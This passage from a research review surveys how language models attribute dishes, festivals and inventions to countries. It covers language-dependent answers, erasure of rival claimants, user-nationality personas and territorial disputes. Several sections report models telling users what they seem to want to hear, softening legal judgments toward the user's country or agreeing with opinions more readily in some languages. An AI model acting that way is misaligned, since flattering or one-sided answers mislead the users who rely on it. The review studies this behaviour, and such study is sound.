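The models were also too confident. The prompt included an instruction to mark uncertain answers as uncertain, yet the models gave a definite answer about 35% of the time when the museum's record was blank. Some of those answers may be correct, since a blank record doesn't show that the model was wrong.

### Recipes with the wrong country in the title

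In *Can LLMs Cook Jamaican Couscous?*, Carichon, Rampa and Farnadi (2026) used text rather than pictures. They took 500 dishes from a collection of human-written recipes covering 130 countries and asked eight models to write their own versions, some from the dish's home country and some from elsewhere, such as a Jamaican version of Moroccan couscous. The models, which anyone can download, were Llama 3 70B, Phi-4, Falcon-40B, Orion-14B, two versions of Google's Gemma and two of Qwen.

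The researchers counted errors by checking which country the model named in the recipe's title. Between 25% and 50% of attributions were wrong, depending on the model, when the prompt didn't mention a country. Even when the prompt named one, between 15% and 40% of attributions didn't match it.

The first of these ranges better reflects what models know about origins. In the other condition, the prompt contained the answer, so a mismatch is mainly a failure to follow instructions. Falcon-40B and Orion-14B generally followed instructions poorly and often wrote short, malformed recipes, which may explain some of the highest error rates.

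The errors clustered on well-known cuisines. South Korea, Morocco, Greece, Thailand, Italy, France, China and the United States appeared most often in mismatches. Most errors confused countries in the same region, and the most common replaced Taiwan or Japan with China, Spain with Italy or Mexico, and Tunisia with Morocco.

This clustering may come partly from the collection, because the same eight countries have the most recipes in it and so had the most chances to appear in a mismatch. The replacements are stronger evidence because they show which country replaced which, although Carichon and colleagues don't report how often each replacement happened in reverse.

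The models replaced Taiwan with China, but they also replaced Japan with China and Tunisia with Morocco. Political bias may explain the Taiwanese substitutions for some models, but a simpler explanation is that models fall back on the most famous cuisine nearby when they don't know a dish's origin. Comparing models from Chinese developers with the others could test this. If only the Chinese models moved Taiwanese dishes to China, while all the models moved Tunisian dishes to Morocco, ignorance would not fully explain the Taiwanese case.

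### Knowing the dish but not the country

A model can recognise a dish and still misplace it. Kim, Thu and colleagues (2025), in *When Tom Eats Kimchi*, showed three models photographs of people with food, in traditional clothing or at festivals. The photographs came from five countries, with 33 for each combination of country and category. For food, the question was which country the dish is most associated with and what it is called. These are the shares of countries that GPT-4o, the best of the three models overall, got right:

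| Country | Food | Clothing | Festivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan | 33% | 79% | 15% |
| Myanmar | 76% | 82% | 33% |
| South Korea | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| United Kingdom | 88% | 91% | 88% |
| United States | 70% | 76% | 70% |

Of the other two models, GLM-4v-Plus and InternVL2.5, one identified the correct country for 42% of the Azerbaijani dishes and the other for none, but the paper's text and table contradict each other about which model got which score. All three models named Azerbaijani dishes much more reliably than they named the country. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because Azerbaijan shares dishes such as plov (a rice dish) and kebabs with its neighbours. The figures are rough because each is based on only 33 photographs. A score of 33%, for example, is compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 50%.

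Some of these "errors" are answers to contested origin questions. The answer key includes Azerbaijani baklava, a pastry that Turks and Greeks also regard as their own. A model that answered "Turkey" was marked wrong, although the photograph may not have shown enough to rule Turkey out. The low score for Azerbaijani food therefore partly reflects gaps in the models' knowledge and partly a question with no single answer.

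The researchers also used an image generator to replace the people in the photographs with people who looked African, Caucasian, East Asian or South Asian, leaving the food or clothing as it was. GPT-4o's score on Azerbaijani clothing fell from 79% to 21% when the wearer looked South Asian, and its average score on Azerbaijani food fell from 33% to 3%. Its score on Korean food never dropped below 97%. The editing may have left small distortions that made the pictures harder to read, but those should have affected the Korean pictures too. A model that has learned little about a cuisine seems to base its answer on whatever else is in the picture.

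### Do newer models do better?

Newer models do better, at least up to GPT-5. Irawan, Hanif and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, ran GPT-5 on WorldCuisines, an older multiple-choice test of food photographs. GPT-5 chose the right dish 92.7% of the time and the right country 78.4% of the time, compared with 88.4% and 66.5% for GPT-4o. The gap between dish and country accuracy narrowed, but GPT-5 still chose the wrong country about one time in five, even though the correct answer was among the options.

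They also built a test with dishes, clothing and musical instruments from more than 50 countries, and the models had to answer without a list of options. GPT-5 named the right country for 67% of the original pictures. When the researchers pasted a small flag of a nearby country into a corner, this fell to 50%, and three quarters of the wrong answers named the flag's country. The flag of a distant country had almost no effect. The error depends on which neighbour's flag is in the picture, so this is not slant either, but it could mislead someone who photographs a dish in a restaurant decorated with a neighbouring country's flag.

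Models sometimes identify a dish's country more reliably than the dish itself. In *World in a Frame* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 named the country 88% of the time and the dish 64% when shown real photographs of food from 10 countries, and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same pattern. A distinctive cuisine can be obvious even when the particular dish is obscure. Models probably misplace familiar dishes mainly where neighbouring countries share their cooking, which is also where origin disputes tend to arise.

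On the larger set of artificially edited pictures, GPT-5 got only 49% of countries right even when the dish appeared alone. But the answer key for that set lists khachapuri, a Georgian cheese bread, under Sudan, and karaage, Japanese fried chicken, under Kenya. A model that correctly answered "Georgia" or "Japan" would have been marked wrong. Anyone who uses such a test as a baseline should check the answer key first.

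Researchers have studied festivals and crafts less than food. *GIMMICK* (Schneider, Holtermann et al., 2025) tested 31 models on 728 entries from UNESCO's records of intangible cultural heritage, covering 144 countries. Models recognised broad origins well but did worse on details, and they did better on food than on rituals. The test counts a country as correct if UNESCO associates it with the entry, even though the tradition may have begun elsewhere.

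More recent results cover related skills. *CulturalMenuBench* (2026) tests reasoning about dishes rather than knowledge of where they come from. GPT-5.1 got 3.4% of its items wrong, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano got 17.8% wrong. None of these studies includes the leading models of late 2026, which probably make fewer mistakes about origins than these figures suggest, though how many fewer is unknown.

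### When ignorance favours the famous

Errors can favor some nations even when they aren't partisan. In the test with flags and landmarks, when GPT-5 gave a wrong answer other than the one the planted clue suggested, it named India 9.1% of the time and China 6.7%. Both countries were also among the three most common wrong answers for every other model that Irawan and colleagues tested. The researchers suspect that pictures from these countries are especially common in the training data.

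This baseline helps to interpret the kimchi case. DeepSeek gave kimchi a Korean origin when asked in Korean, so it had the relevant information, and the models in these studies rarely misplaced Korean food. Ignorance is therefore a weak explanation for its answer in Chinese, although it may have interpreted the word for kimchi differently. The same answer about a disputed Azerbaijani dish would be much weaker evidence of something other than ignorance, because a model may misplace Azerbaijani food even when nobody disputes its origin.

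Ignorance can shift credit from an obscure cuisine to a famous one. For example, two neighbouring cuisines, one famous and one obscure, might have 100 dishes each. If a model wrongly attributes 5 of the famous cuisine's dishes to the obscure one, and 30 of the obscure cuisine's dishes to the famous one, it credits the famous cuisine with 125 dishes and the obscure one with 75. Removing national preferences from the model would not correct these errors, because they come from ignorance.

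## Do answers change with the language of the question?

Answers do change with the language of the question, though mostly less than DeepSeek's answers about kimchi suggest. In two large experiments, one about foods and the other about inventions, models named a country or an inventor more often when the question was in the language associated with that country or inventor. Neither experiment measured how often a model completely reverses its answer between languages, as DeepSeek did.

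An answer can change between languages in three ways. In the most serious, the model gives incompatible origins in different languages. DeepSeek's answers about kimchi are an example, if the Korean and Chinese questions were about the same dish.

A model can also name different claimants in different languages without contradicting itself. Asked in English who invented the radio, it might credit the Italian Guglielmo Marconi and mention Nikola Tesla. Asked in Russian, it might credit Marconi and add that the Russian physicist Alexander Popov demonstrated a receiver in 1895. Both answers could be accurate, but the English one leaves out Popov.

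The mildest shift is in emphasis. Both answers mention the same claimants but differ in their order, the space each one gets or how confident the wording is. An answer about borscht could spend a paragraph on Ukraine and half a sentence on Russia, or the reverse. These shifts are hard to count, and neither experiment reports them by language.

### Post-Soviet dishes in Russian and Ukrainian

Lavrouk, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *What are Foundation Models Cooking in the Post-Soviet World?*, built a collection of dishes called BORSCH. They started from Wikidata, a database related to Wikipedia, but fewer than a fifth of the dishes they found there came from a post-Soviet country. To find more, they searched a large body of web text for phrases that tend to come just before a dish's name, and human annotators picked out the real dishes. The full collection has 1,147 dishes in Russian and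 823 in Ukrainian. The comparison between the languages uses 433 post-Soviet dishes that have a name in both.

Annotators fluent in Russian or Ukrainian researched each dish and listed its country or countries of origin. For chak-chak, a popular sweet, the answer key lists Russia, where Tatars and Bashkirs make it, as well as Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan. The stated reason is that it is a common delicacy in all five countries, which is better evidence of who eats it now than of where it originated. The annotators were also told to flag any dish for which they couldn't find several sources that agreed, so that the researchers could exclude it. The most disputed dishes may therefore be missing.

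Two open models from 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, answered typed questions about the dishes, and related models answered questions about photographs of them. The question had five wordings in each language. Software then picked out the country names from the replies.

Because a dish can have several correct countries, simply marking each answer right or wrong would be too crude. Lavrouk and colleagues used the Jaccard score, which takes the number of countries that are in both the answer and the key, and divides it by the number that are in at least one of them. If the key for a dish is Russia and Ukraine, the possible scores include these:

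| Model's answer | Countries in both lists | Countries in at least one list | Jaccard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and Ukraine | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Russia, Ukraine and Belarus | 2 | 3 | 2/3 |
| Russia | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Ukraine | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Poland | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The score penalises a model both for leaving out a correct country and for adding a wrong one. But a model's average score can be the same in two languages even if every answer changes. If Russia and Ukraine are both correct, a model that answers "Russia" in Russian and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian scores one half each time.

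About 150 of the 433 dishes (35%) have both Russia and Ukraine among their origins. When asked about these dishes in Russian, models named Russia more often than Ukraine, and when asked in Ukrainian, they did the reverse. The tilt was generally stronger in Russian, and stronger for typed questions than for photographs. An answer that names both countries adds one to each country's count, so the tilt must come from answers that named only one of the two. Some of these were probably erasures, though an answer could omit Ukraine and still name Belarus.

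This is the best evidence so far that the language of a question affects answers about foods that two nations share. The effect doesn't seem to depend on the developer having a stake in the matter, since one model is American and the other Chinese.

The models also named Russia and Ukraine too often, giving them as the origin of dishes from elsewhere. Lavrouk and colleagues describe this as over-predicting the country linked to the query language. That description fits the shared dishes well, but some of the over-prediction has little to do with language, because the models named both countries too often in both languages. They also did badly on dishes from the Caucasus and Central Asia. When the researchers asked several popular chatbots in Russian about *kivirma*, a pastry from a region of Moldova called Gagauzia where many people speak Russian, each named a different post-Soviet country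 and none was right, apparently because they didn't know the dish.

Another problem is that the models answered somewhat different questions in the two languages. In Russian, three of the five questions are about origin: where the dish comes from, where it arose and which countries count as its homeland. The other two are about where people customarily serve it and where it is popular or traditional. In Ukrainian, only two are about origin, and the other three are about where the dish is traditional or popular, where people cook it and where they eat it. A question about where people eat a dish tends to produce a longer list, which is more likely to include both Russia and Ukraine. This could explain why the tilt was weaker in Ukrainian, but it doesn't explain well why the tilt changed direction.

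Asking the same questions in a third language, such as Polish, would also have helped. If models asked in Polish named Russia and Ukraine equally often for the shared dishes, then Russian and Ukrainian would each be pulling answers towards its own country. If they favoured Russia as much as they did in Russian, only the Ukrainian answers would need a special explanation.

### Disputed inventions in twelve languages

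The experiment on inventions does include languages whose speakers have no stake in the dispute. In *Same question, different history*, William Guey and four colleagues chose 21 disputes over inventions and discoveries, including the telephone, the airplane, printing with movable type and insulin. In June 2026 they asked 11 models about these disputes in 12 languages. Five of the models came from Chinese developers, five from American ones and one from the French company Mistral. The models included DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Chat.

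Each dispute had an open question, "Who invented X?", and at least one paired question, "Who invented X, A or B?", asked with the two names in both orders. The analysis covers 75,896 answers, rather than the 27,720 that two questions per dispute would give, because of the reversed orders and the disputes with several claimants.

In 60.5% of these answers, the model presented the credit as fully contested. In another 34.9%, it put one claimant first but named a rival or mentioned that people disagree. The remaining 4.6% were erasures. So these models usually tell the user about the dispute, whatever the language.

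The language did affect which claimants they mentioned. The in-language advantage is how much more often models name a claimant when the question is in the claimant's associated language, in percentage points. These are some of the results:

| Claimant | Dispute | Associated language | Named in that language | Named in other languages | In-language advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Popov | Radio | Russian | 85% | 48% | +37 |
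| Bi Sheng | Movable type | Chinese | 98% | 79% | +19 |
| Alberto Santos-Dumont | Airplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% | +15 |
| Philipp Reis | Telephone | German | 65% | 51% | +14 |
| Choe Yun-ui | Movable type | Korean | 71% | 59% | +11 |
| Antonio Meucci | Telephone | Italian | 89% | 83% | +6 |
| Wright brothers | Airplane | English | 99% | 98% | +2 |
| Alexander Graham Bell | Telephone | English | 100% | 100% | 0 |
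| Carl Wilhelm Scheele | Oxygen | Swedish | 86% | 87% | −1 |
| Nicolae Paulescu | Insulin | Romanian | 68% | 69% | −1 |

Some advantages differ by a point from the gap between the two percentages because of rounding.

Dominant English-language figures such as Bell, the Wright brothers and Isaac Newton appear in nearly every answer in every language, so asking in English can't make models mention them much more often. Someone who asks about the telephone in Italian will hear about Bell and probably Meucci, while someone who asks in English will also hear about Bell but is a little less likely to hear about Meucci. Models mentioned some figures from outside the English-speaking world just as consistently, naming Dmitri Mendeleev, Carl Benz and Gottfried Leibniz in practically every answer about the periodic table, the automobile and calculus, respectively.

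Popov is an extreme case. Only ten of the 55 entries in the full list show an advantage of 10 points or more, and the median advantage is 2 points. In the study's control, the three claimants to magnetic resonance imaging, a method of medical scanning, all have English as their associated language, so there is no contrast between national languages. Yet models named one of them, Peter Mansfield, 4 points more often in English, with a confidence interval of 2 to 5 points. An advantage of that size elsewhere in the list is therefore weak evidence that a national claim influenced the answers.

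Guey and colleagues conclude that the advantage goes to lower-status claimants from outside the English-speaking world. Most of the large gains do go to them, but the advantage isn't dependable. None of the four claimants associated with Swedish, Danish or Romanian gained more than a point. Models already named two of them about 95% of the time, so those two could gain little, but Scheele and Paulescu could have gained more. Asking about insulin in Romanian doesn't seem to make models more likely to mention Paulescu, although the data can't rule out a gain of up to 6 points.

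### How large is the effect?

Guey and colleagues combined the claimants into one estimate using a statistical model that adjusts for answer length, question form, and how prominent and how honoured each claimant is. The odds ratio was 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 2.43).

The odds of naming someone are the chance that a model names them divided by the chance that it doesn't. If models name a claimant in half of their answers, the odds are 1 to 1. Multiplying these odds by 1.8 gives 1.8 to 1, so the claimant appears in 64% of answers. A claimant who starts at 90% would rise only to 94%. An 80% increase in the odds is therefore much smaller than an 80% increase in mentions, and the average gain across the whole sample is 6.3 percentage points.

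For the open questions alone, the odds ratio is 3.01, which would take a claimant from 50% to 75%. The higher figure makes sense because a question that already names Popov leaves less for the language to change. It is probably also the better guide to what users experience, since most people who wonder about kimchi ask where it comes from without listing the candidates. But it is less precise, with a confidence interval from 2.00 to 4.55.

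The overall result doesn't depend on Popov. When the researchers removed any one dispute, the odds ratio stayed between 1.48 and 1.93. Longer answers name more people, but answers in a claimant's associated language were slightly shorter than the others on average. The language models that coded the answers may also have detected a name more easily in its own script. Names written in the Latin alphabet, however, look the same in all the languages that use it. Among claimants whose associated language is one of these, the odds ratio falls to 1.49 but remains clearly above 1.

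The researchers also counted how many of eight kinds of official honour each claimant has at home, such as a stamp, a statue or a national holiday. Claimants with more honours tended to gain more in their own language, and Popov has all eight. But some claimants with none of these honours also gained. Choe Yun-ui gained 11 points, and Jost Bürgi, a Swiss clockmaker and claimant to the invention of logarithms, gained 9 points in German.

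### When the answer names only one claimant

The overall erasure rate of 4.6% understates the problem for ordinary users, because more than four fifths of the answers were to paired questions. Models erased all rivals in 11.2% of answers to the open question but only 3.1% of answers to the paired ones.

Part of that drop follows from the definition of erasure. An answer such as "Bell invented it, not Meucci" doesn't count as an erasure because it names a rival, even though it dismisses him. Still, a reader who sees both names knows there is something to look up. Asking whether lavash is Armenian or Turkish will therefore probably produce a more complete answer than asking where it comes from, but only someone who already knows about the dispute can ask the question that way.

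Erasure also varied a lot between disputes:

| Dispute | Erasures |
|---|---|
| Insulin | 23.6% |
| Liquid-fuel rocket | 16.2% |
| Airplane | 10.0% |
| Periodic table | 9.0% |
| Automobile | 6.4% |
| Telephone | 1.7% |
| Radio | 0.8% |
| Calculus | 0.0% |

Guey and colleagues note that where erasure is common, a dominant English-language claimant tends to face less famous rivals. In the insulin dispute, Frederick Banting of Canada faces Paulescu. In the rocket dispute, the American Robert Goddard faces Hermann Oberth, whose associated language is German, and the Russian Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. But the dominant figure is Russian in the periodic table dispute and German in the automobile dispute. One claimant is much more famous than the others in all these cases, and the English language may be just one common reason for that.

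These rates aren't fully comparable because the disputes had different mixes of questions. The number of answers per dispute implies that one in three insulin questions was open, compared with one in fifteen for the radio. If nearly all the insulin erasures came from the open question, models gave it a single settled answer about 70% of the time. The figures for Paulescu are consistent with this. Two thirds of the insulin questions contained his name, and models named him in 69% of their answers, about what one would expect if they mentioned him when the question did and seldom otherwise.

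The choice of model also made a large difference. Grok 4.3 erased rivals in 11.5% of its answers and Qwen3.6 Plus in 10.3%, while GLM-5.1 did so in 0.7%. Answer length can't fully explain this difference. Shorter answers have less room to mention rivals, but Qwen3.6 Plus wrote some of the longest answers, and GPT-5.3 Chat, which wrote some of the shortest, erased rivals in only 3.2%. Erasure was most common when the query was in Hindi.

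### Is the answer in the local language better informed?

A shift towards the local claimant isn't always a fault. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports that eight models scored 8.8 points higher on questions about Chinese culture when asked in Chinese than when asked in English. Models also generally did better on questions about Indonesian and Iranian culture in the local language. So the extra mentions of Bi Sheng in Chinese may reflect knowledge that the other answers lack. Bi Sheng printed with movable type about four centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, and an answer about who came first ought to mention him in any language. On this view, the problem is the 21% of answers in other languages that leave him out, not the Chinese answers.

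The local language isn't reliably better, though. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested 18 open models on mythology, in English and in a living language connected with each tradition. The models did better in English for some cultures and worse for others. Asking five questions in each language also recovered a wider range of knowledge than asking ten in English, so a user who reads both languages would do well to ask in both.

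Whether an answer still names the rival claimant helps distinguish better knowledge from partiality. In the inventions study, models almost always named Marconi whatever the language, so the Russian answers mostly added Popov without dropping Marconi. A Russian reader who gets both names is better informed than an English reader who gets one. The BORSCH results for shared dishes are more worrying because the tilt came from answers that left a country out. A Russian speaker who is told only that a shared dish is Russian gets less information than the model could have given. However, the models in that study were older and weaker, and newer ones may be more likely to name both countries.

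Some of the shift may come from a general tendency to match cultural references to the language of the question. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) finds that models give culturally different answers in different languages even to generic requests for advice. A model that uses Korean examples when answering in Korean will also tend to use them when asked about fermented cabbage. This could mislead the reader, but it doesn't show that the model is biased toward Korea's claims.

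### How far this carries over to foods, festivals and artifacts

No published experiment appears to have asked current models about disputed foods, festivals or artifacts in many languages. BORSCH covers food, but only in two languages and with models from 2024. *CulturalMenuBench* is multilingual but doesn't test origins, and *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* covers territory and history instead. There is little on festivals beyond the South Korean agency's question about Dano, and there seems to be nothing comparable on looted or disputed artifacts.

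The findings on inventions are therefore the main evidence about recent models, but they cover a narrow set of cases. Most of the disputes concern Western science and technology, and nine of the twelve languages are European. Bi Sheng is the only Chinese claimant whose results the study analyses, so the gain for him is weak evidence of what models will say in Chinese about kimchi or the Dragon Boat Festival.

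The effect could also be larger for foods than for inventions, because the name of a dish often hints at a nationality, as with the two Chinese words for kimchi, while the question "Who invented the radio?" does not. It could also be smaller, because a model can easily say that a soup belongs to a whole region, while the expected answer to an invention question is a person. Nobody has measured which of these differences matters more.

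Translation can also distort a test. *CulturalMenuBench* used three language models to check the translated text for 412 candidate dishes, and the models rejected about 4% of it. That isn't a high error rate, but it could matter when the effect being measured is small. The average language effect in the inventions study was only 6.3 points.

The dispute over movable type comes closest to cultural heritage. Koreans' pride in early printing has less to do with Choe Yun-ui than with the *Jikji*, a Buddhist book printed with metal type in the city of Cheongju in 1377. The book is now in France's national library, and many Koreans want it back. But the study counted the names of people, so an answer that praised the *Jikji* at length without mentioning Choe would count as leaving out the Korean claimant. Choe's 11 points may therefore understate how much the Korean claim gains when the question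 is in Korean. Most foods and festivals would pose a similar problem because they have no inventor to name.

The inventions study also can't separate the effect of the question's language from the effect of the answer's language. The researchers gave no instruction about language, and the models replied in the query language 99.2% of the time. Popov's gain could therefore come from the models reading the question in Russian or from their writing the answer in Russian. Asking in Russian and requesting an answer in English would help distinguish the two, and Guey and colleagues call this kind of experiment the most informative next step.

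Models don't always answer in the language of the question. Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova (2026), in *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring*, translated 182 conversations into German, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic and had the user switch languages partway through. When the user switched back to English, GPT-5 replied in English more than 95% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 and Cohere's Command R+ did so less than 8% of the time and otherwise kept to the earlier language. If models give a claimant more prominence when they answer in its language, a bilingual user who asks about kimchi in English could get the Chinese version of the answer because the conversation began in Chinese.

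## Do answers change with the user's nationality or the developer's country?

Telling a model the user's nationality changes its answer, but the one recent experiment that tested this carefully found only a slight average shift in favour of the user's country. The developer's country seems to matter for some models on some subjects. None of this evidence concerns foods or festivals, and the closest results are about war, borders and values. No published experiment appears to have told a model the user's nationality and then asked where a dish or custom comes from.

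The user's nationality, the developer's country and the language of the question often coincide, so their effects are easy to confuse. When a Korean asks a Korean company's chatbot about kimchi in Korean, nobody can tell from the answer which of the three influenced it.

| Signal | Example | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality the user states | "I'm from Ukraine" | Change only the country in that sentence |
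| Nationality the model guesses | The user writes in Ukrainian and names no country | Change only the language |
| Developer's country | A Chinese company built the model | Change only the model |

Changing the language is an imperfect test of whether a model guesses the user's nationality, because the information a model has learned may also differ between languages. *Same question, different history*, for example, varied the language and the model but never specified who was asking, so its results can't show whether the models were guessing.

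### When users say where they are from

*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on hypothetical violations of international law, such as an army bombing an apartment building. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in which country attacked the other, for example Russia attacking Ukraine or Ukraine attacking Russia. The models had to classify the act legally, rate its severity, or argue for one side.

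To test the effect of nationality, the researchers added a sentence before the scenario describing the user as "a law student", a law student from the attacking country, or a law student from the country under attack. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then compared pairs of answers without seeing who the user was, and judged which was kinder to the attacker.

The main comparison is between answers given to users from the two opposing countries. A pair of answers scores +1 if the difference favours the user's country, −1 if it goes against that country, and 0 if there is no clear direction. Each model's index is the average score over 256 pairs.

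| Model | Shifted towards the user's country | Shifted away | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 21% | 9% | 0.12 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 33% | 23% | 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 21% | 15% | 0.06 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 20% | 14% | 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12% | 7% | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 26% | 21% | 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 23% | 20% | 0.03 |

Only the index for Qwen3.5-397B is statistically distinguishable from zero, but the other models may still be influenced by nationality. With 256 pairs, Mistral's 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.13. All seven values are positive, which would be unlikely if there were no tendency, although the models answered the same questions and so aren't fully independent evidence. The most plausible reading is a small tendency to please the user.

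The pattern is clearer in the two Qwen models than in the average. Both were significantly softer on the attacker when the user came from the attacking country than when the user was the plain law student (indices of 0.18 and 0.16). No model became significantly harsher when the user came from the country under attack. The nearest heritage case may be a British user asking about the Parthenon sculptures, since an honest answer could reflect badly on the user's country. It is unknown whether models soften that answer.

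These results may not apply well to heritage questions. The scenarios were hypothetical and in English. Two of the four tasks also assigned the model a side to defend, which leaves less room for the user's nationality to matter than a question about borscht, where the model can choose whom to credit.

### Why any added sentence changes the answer

The user's nationality had little effect on the direction of the answers, but the answers still changed a lot. The judge scored the differences between answers to users from the two countries at about 3.3 on average, on a scale from 0 to 15.

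Most of that difference would probably have appeared anyway. In a separate check, Abboud and colleagues changed only the opening of the prompt, from "Consider the following scenario" to "Please consider the following scenario". The judge still scored the differences at 2.5 on average and found no difference in only 7% of pairs. This check used a slightly different set of questions, so the comparison is rough.

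When two continuations of an answer are almost equally likely, a trivial change to the prompt can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice. This happens even when the model always picks the most likely continuation, as these models did in nearly all cases. A persona also carries information besides nationality, so a model may give a law student more citations than it would give a tourist.

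Someone who tells a chatbot "I'm Korean", asks about kimchi again and gets a different answer has learned very little about the effect of nationality. A fairer comparison would be to ask many questions, each with "I'm a student from Korea", "I'm a student from China" and "I'm a student", and see whether the answers change in a consistent direction.

### Answering as a citizen or a peacekeeper

In an older experiment, *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) assigned a nationality to the model instead of the user. It introduced BorderLines, a set of 726 multiple-choice questions about 251 disputed territories. Each question asks which claimant a territory belongs to, in English and in the claimants' languages, 49 languages in all.

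Their basic measure, the concurrence score, is 100 if two answers name the same country and 0 if they don't. For the 161 territories with one clear controlling country, according to Wikipedia, they compared the model's answers with that country. They averaged the scores separately for questions in the controller's language and questions in the other claimants' languages. Their measure of geopolitical bias is the gap between these averages as a share of the second one:

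bias = (score in the controller's language − score in other claimants' languages) ÷ score in other claimants' languages

A model that names the same country in every language scores zero, and so does random guessing, so a low value doesn't mean that the answers are right. These are the results for the GPT-4 of early 2023:

| Instruction | Score in the controller's language | Score in other claimants' languages | Bias |
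|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 76.9 | 63.2 | 21.6% |
| Begin "As a citizen of" the claimant country | 80.6 | 60.3 | 33.8% |
| Begin "As a UN peacekeeper" | 74.6 | 67.7 | 10.2% |

The citizen persona increased the bias by half but moved each average by less than four points. When GPT-4 answered in a rival claimant's language as a citizen of that country, it still named the controlling country about 60% of the time. The persona always matched the language of the question, so the experiment didn't test conflicts between the two, such as a Ukrainian citizen asking in Russian.

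The evidence for the peacekeeper persona as a simple remedy is weaker than it appears in the table. The prompt also included an instruction to follow each territory's internationally recognised status, which may have caused the improvement. For territories without a single controller, the persona reduced consistency across languages from 65.6 to 56.3.

The peacekeeper persona, which tells the model to be neutral without specifying which answer is neutral, also had mixed effects in the three cases that Li and colleagues examine in detail. Without a persona, GPT-4 assigned Crimea to Russia when asked in Russian and to Ukraine when asked in Ukrainian. With the persona, it chose Ukraine in both languages. But the persona made answers in the other two cases less consistent. GPT-4 had assigned the Golan Heights to Israel in both Hebrew and Arabic, and the persona changed its Arabic answer to Syria.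 Its answers about Taiwan also began to differ between simplified and traditional Chinese.

Each of the Crimea answers mentioned the rival position. In Russian, GPT-4 added that many countries regard Crimea as occupied Ukrainian territory. The questions also required the model to pick one country and avoid saying "unknown", so the answers were more one-sided than ordinary ones would be. Territorial disputes are more like disputes over artifacts than disputes over food, because somebody controls a peninsula or holds a sculpture, but nobody controls a dish.

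### Guessing a country from the language

Most users don't state their nationality, but a model may still guess it. In *We're Cooked!*, Gorovaia, Henestrosa and Yamshchikov (2026) exposed such guesses by asking eight models to translate a recipe into the language of an unnamed "enemy", "aggressor", "coloniser" or "neighbour". A model can't do this without assuming the user's country, so the sensible response is to ask.

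The requests came in English and 16 other languages. Some were for the recipe of a dish associated with the language, such as borscht for Ukrainian or bibimbap for Korean, and others were for a pancake recipe, which gave no clue about the country. The 15,680 responses include ten repeats of each prompt at a setting that removes most randomness, so the number of independent observations is closer to 1,568.

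Models usually chose a translation language without asking the user. Requests in Ukrainian, Georgian, Armenian and Azerbaijani led to translations into Russian in all eight models, while requests in Hebrew led to Arabic and requests in Thai led to Lao. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked for clarification most often. Claude produced 11 different combinations of request and translation language and GPT-5 produced 25, compared with 35 to 42 for each of the four Chinese models.

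Some of the guesses are poor. Armenia and Azerbaijan have fought each other repeatedly, so Russian is an odd answer for either country's "enemy". Russian was also the most common choice overall, which suggests that models often defaulted to a prominent language of the region instead of inferring who the user's enemy might be. Inferring the user's country from their language is also unreliable. The study used Spanish requests to represent Costa Rica, but Spanish alone doesn't identify that country.

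The choice was more concentrated for pancakes than for national dishes. With pancakes, models had little to go on besides the request's language, while a national dish gave them a second clue. The name of the food in a contested origin question may likewise suggest who is asking. But the study didn't test questions about where a dish came from, and its prompts could state the dish's national origin. It shows that models will assume a nationality when a task forces them to, but not whether they do so when someone simply asks about borscht.

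Some evidence suggests that models often don't adapt their answers to a user's background even when they can infer it. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested whether models use the measurement units that suit the user's background. The models could infer the background and recall the right convention, but often failed to apply it unless the prompt took them through these steps in order. They adapted more as cues about the user's background accumulated.

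### Do models agree more readily in some languages?

People also ask leading questions, such as "Lavash is Armenian, isn't it?" If sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, varies by language, models will agree with speakers of some languages more often than with speakers of others.

Aldahlawi, Rahman and Ahmad (2026), in *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs*, took 353 opinions on abortion, atheism, feminism and climate change and put them to three small models from 2024. Each prompt attributed the opinion to a friend of the user and asked whether the model agreed, disagreed or was neutral. These are the shares of opinions that each model agreed with:

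| Language | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 21% | 45% | 36% |
| Chinese | 8% | 18% | 43% |
| English | 3% | 18% | 11% |
| French | 12% | 18% | 43% |
| Portuguese | 6% | 10% | 2% |
| Spanish | 4% | 25% | 35% |

The language clearly mattered. GPT-4o mini agreed with 118 of the opinions in only one of the six languages, and for 74 of them that language was Arabic. Aldahlawi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce conservative attitudes from Arabic and Chinese text. That may explain some of the results, but not why Gemini agreed with 35% of the opinions in Spanish and 2% in Portuguese. Differences in translation could be part of the reason, since the Spanish example in the study leaves out the question about the model's stance.

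It is also doubtful how much of this is sycophancy. The opinion belonged to a friend, and the user might have disagreed with it. A model can also agree with a reasonable statement because it is reasonable. A better test would present the opinion, and then its opposite, as the user's own and count how often the model agrees with both. For contested origins, that would mean asking one model to confirm that lavash is Armenian and, in a new conversation, that it is Turkish.

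### Memory and stored profiles

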